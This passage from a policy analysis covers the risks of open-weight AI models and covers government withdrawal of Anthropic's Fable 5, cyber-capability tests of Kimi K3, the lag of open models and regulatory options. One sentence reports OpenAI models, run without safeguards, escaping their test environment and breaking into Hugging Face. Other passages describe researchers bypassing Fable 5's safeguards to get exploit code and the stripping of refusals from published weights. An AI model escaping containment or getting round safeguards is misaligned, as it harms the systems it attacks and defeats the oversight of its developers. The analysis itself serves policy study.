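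Filtering is also more promising for some subjects than others. A maker can remove texts about dangerous viruses and still have a useful chatbot. Casper and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to attack computers overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend them, and it is unclear whether filtering can separate the two.

Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer approach that may suit makers that offer both hosted and open versions of a model. During training, the maker confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights. It can delete that part before publishing the model and still offer the complete version to trusted users through its own service.

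### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025. They noted how much detail each report gave about filtering data for safety, and whether it described tests of deliberately altered versions of the models.

| Model family | Maker | Filtering data for safety | Tests of altered versions |
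|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | Not mentioned |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | Not mentioned |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
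| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| LLaDA 8B | GSAI-ML | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering. A maker may have done more than it reported, and the smaller models in the list are probably less dangerous than gpt-oss. But R1 is a large model, and its technical report describes no test of what an attacker could turn it into. The survey stops in October 2025, and at least one of these makers, Z.AI, has since let outsiders examine a model before publishing its weights.

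Researchers increasingly treat such tests as a minimum. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. There is no standard way to do this yet. *TamperBench* (2026) describes how studies use different attacks, imagined attackers and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. It provides a public set of tests and uses it to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Outsiders can run these tests without the maker's help, but usually only after the weights are public, when a bad result can no longer stop the release.

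### The use of gpt-oss since its release

People download the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone, according to Casper and colleagues. As with other open models, download counts are poor evidence of how people use the model, and OpenAI has no logs from private copies to check its forecast that the release would add little harm.

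## Fable 5 and Kimi K3: what governments can do about hosted and published models

OpenAI could decide for itself when gpt-oss was safe enough to publish. A government worried about another developer's model has fewer options, which depend largely on where the weights are. In June 2026 an American order led to a hosted model's withdrawal worldwide. In July British and American officials tested a Chinese model whose maker was about to publish the weights. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking, but they had no power to delay the release.

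### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find software flaws before attackers do.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, as the company described that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control, a rule that requires the government's permission before certain goods or technology go abroad or to foreigners. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to supply the models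 to any foreign person. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the United States had applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never before to a model itself.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If the tests were sound, this is a good argument that the bypass posed little marginal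 risk, though Anthropic was judging its own product.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what the company had changed about foreign nationals' access, the subject of the order.

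Central control was very effective here. One order to one company ended all use of the model, and nobody got it back until the company had corrected the safeguards. But although the order concerned foreigners, it cut off everyone with access, a group Anthropic put in the hundreds of millions. The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence lost it for two weeks, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

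Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, since every known safeguard fails against some narrow attack. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a fair and transparent process set out in law. No such process seems to exist yet. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models up to 30 days before release, according to the policy programme Aspen Digital (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the system's rules, so outsiders did not know which models they covered.

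The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American hosted models. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that it revealed a government "kill switch" and helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the shutdown helped the company market GLM-5.2 but did not prompt it to develop the model.

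### Eleven days with Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, the company could have corrected the model for every user or withdrawn it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tested how well K3 could hack and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. In the first test, each model received 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious stage, which the most capable models reached in 20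 of the 41 cases on average.

The second test simulated a company network with about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could matter, since an attacker can try again.

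A real network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its designers had built in for the attacker. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this work. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. K3 was much less capable than the American models, but an ordinary user could use its full ability.

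The British and American governments had no authority over Moonshot, so they could only ask for a delay, warn defenders or threaten penalties. The finding that K3 was "significantly below" the leading models also gave them weak grounds for emergency measures. A far more alarming result would have strengthened their case but given them no more power over the release.

American officials did threaten penalties that week, but for a different reason. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. The treasury secretary said that the options included sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, but Moonshot still published the weights.

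The Chinese government was in a better position to stop the release. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for more open source in AI but also for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Uren mentions reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models.

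### How far open models are behind

If open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, governments and companies have some time to prepare for capabilities that will soon be freely available. Researchers measure the lag by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the earliest hosted model that did as well as the open-weight one, and counting the time between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the network described above, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. For open models released between January and September 2025,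 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Several others have measured the gap since the spring. Two papers did so for the research organisation Epoch AI: *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared general ability, and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, also used general benchmarks. AISI tested Moonshot's next model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

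| Month in 2026 | Subject of the tests | Open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| December | Hacking, on new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

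These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A model can be three months behind in general and six months behind in hacking. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests may understate the gap because developers can prepare a model for them, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in the training data.

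The gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 from June, so the gap is four months to the hosted launch and five to publication. The publication date is the relevant one for anyone worried about the loss of control.

Comparing release dates also understates the gap because it ignores the wait for the next open model. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and every four months somebody publishes an open model that is four months behind. The gap then grows from four months to almost eight before the next open release, and averages six.

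AISI describes the gap between hosted and downloadable models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before anyone can download an unmonitored model that can find the same ones. The downloadable model may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

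Four to seven months is not long for this work. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic and its partners used an earlier Mythos model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May they had confirmed 1,587 serious vulnerabilities and reported about 530 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The work had started only in April, so the pace has probably improved, but Anthropic and its partners were finding flaws much faster than maintainers were fixing them.

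A finished fix protects people only once they install it. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could use a published fix to attack software before users had received the update. For flaws like these, there may be almost no time to prepare.

### Control after publication

Most people who use published weights still depend on somebody else for hardware, downloads or customers. Governments can put rules on those suppliers.

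Governments can probably best limit misuse of the largest published models through cloud companies, which rent out computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or use a company that runs K3 as a service. That company has an operator's usual controls, such as keeping logs and banning users.

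A firm that rents out bare computers has less information. It can check who its customers are, but it would have to inspect their data to learn what they ask a model, and many lawful customers rent hardware to keep that data private. Cloud controls also miss anyone who rents in another country, gives a false identity or runs a smaller model at home. An American proposal for cloud companies to report certain foreign customers never took effect.

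Chip controls mainly affect developers, who need large numbers of advanced chips to train a new model. The US House Select Committee on the CCP finds that China's difficulties in making chips have left it with weaker chips and less capable models, but that it also lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips and gets around the controls by renting computing power through the cloud. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but no longer determine which country leads in AI. The controls do not prevent anyone from running a published model on chips they already have, or an American criminal from buying chips in the US.

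People who want a convenient download, including most businesses, use model repositories such as Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues suggest moving identity checks and usage monitoring to these repositories and to the companies that deploy models, since the developer no longer controls access. This could slow the spread of versions that have had their refusals removed. It wouldn't affect people who already have a copy, get one from a friend or use a repository in another country, and Moonshot could publish K3 in China without an American website.

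Businesses that build products on a model are easier to regulate, because governments can locate them, check their records and penalise them. A government can forbid them to use certain models or require tests first. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. Under such a rule, the July evaluation of K3 could have determined whether American companies were allowed to offer it. Testing would protect their customers from carelessly made products, but it would not affect a gang that runs the model privately.

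Criminal law covers people whom the other controls miss if the police can identify and arrest them, but it usually takes effect late. In July a British court sentenced two members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers, to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. The US Justice Department links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Uren also cites an expert on young offenders who says the FBI does not arrest minors, so some suspects remain free until they turn 18. Hackers who work for a state and criminals in countries that won't extradite them may never face trial.

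### Restricting the most capable releases

Supporters of restriction can point to how quickly Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up. In June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusted, and the American government thought a narrow flaw in the public version's safeguards was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing it. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had similar results on AISI's new simulated networks. It makes little sense to guard a hosted model so strictly and ignore an open one of about the same ability.

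American policy has tended not to restrict open-weight models. A rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control, but it did not cover open-weight models. Two bills from July 2026 come closer to restricting them. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. Developers could not do that to copies of published weights, so the bill might effectively ban open release of the models it covers.

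Some supporters of open models have become less certain. In late October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October", Lambert re-examined his own position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the strain on security teams might be a sign that the system was working. These vulnerabilities are weak evidence for restricting open models, since hosted models can find flaws too.

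The main objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. An American ban would bind Amazon but not Moonshot, and the leading open models are Chinese. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on the Chinese models in July. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. Lawful companies would obey it and lose a cheap tool, while criminals could get the weights from abroad. There is also a constitutional difficulty. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case they do.

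This objection would be much weaker if China restricted releases too. Uren suspects it will, because its government is unlikely to let developers publish powerful hacking tools for long. If he is right, an agreement between the two countries could cover most of the important developers. Until then, a ban in one country would mostly change which models its own companies use.

Restricting published models would also make everyone more dependent on a few companies. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models without safeguards when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hosting companies could reduce this problem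 by giving vetted defenders special access, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but the June order interrupted that access too.

### Supporting safer open models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) starts from the fact that other countries will keep publishing models. Hedlin argues that if American companies stop publishing theirs, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones, which may have weaker safeguards. He wants the government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Agencies that need to run models on their own computers would prefer secure American ones. Companies with leading closed models could also sell American open-weight developers the right to train on those models' answers.

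Hedlin also argues that if both countries publish advanced models, they can accept the same limits, whereas a proposal for limits from a country that publishes none would look like an attempt to hold back its rival.

There is also a commercial reason to offer an alternative. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares Chinese model companies to the telecoms supplier Huawei because these companies give the weights away and sell the technology around them. A customer can always keep a downloaded copy, but may still rely on the supplier for services and the next version.

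A safer model does not remove the less safe ones, however, and an attacker can choose whichever suits him best. The American model would also have to be good enough to attract other users, and by Raschka's count Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. No one yet has safeguards that reliably survive tampering. Hedlin's programme would therefore do more to help ordinary businesses and their customers than to stop determined criminals, at least until the research improves.

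### Strengthening defences

Aspen Digital argues that the US government has focused too much on restricting models and too little on helping the organisations that attackers will target. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told company leaders to act within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive AI from people who would misuse it.

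This approach works against every model, whether hosted, open, Chinese or stolen, and it does not require catching anyone or getting another country's consent. GLM-5.2 and both Kimi models are already public, so governments need better defences even if they restrict every future model.

Defenders need help using a model as well as access to one. Many have no experience judging whether a reported flaw is real, and Aspen Digital warns that they would mostly receive noise. It proposes that the American cybersecurity agency publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, with worked examples, guidance on checking results and training for staff. Small organisations would also need people to install the fixes, which costs more than access to a model.

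Defences also have to improve faster than the models do. Tse and colleagues account for this in their rule for publishing, which may permit a model's release only in societies that can absorb the harm. Whether to allow release may also depend on the type of misuse. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, but no equivalent update can protect a population from a new pathogen. A government could reasonably rely on better defences against hacking while restricting the release of models that would help someone make a biological weapon.
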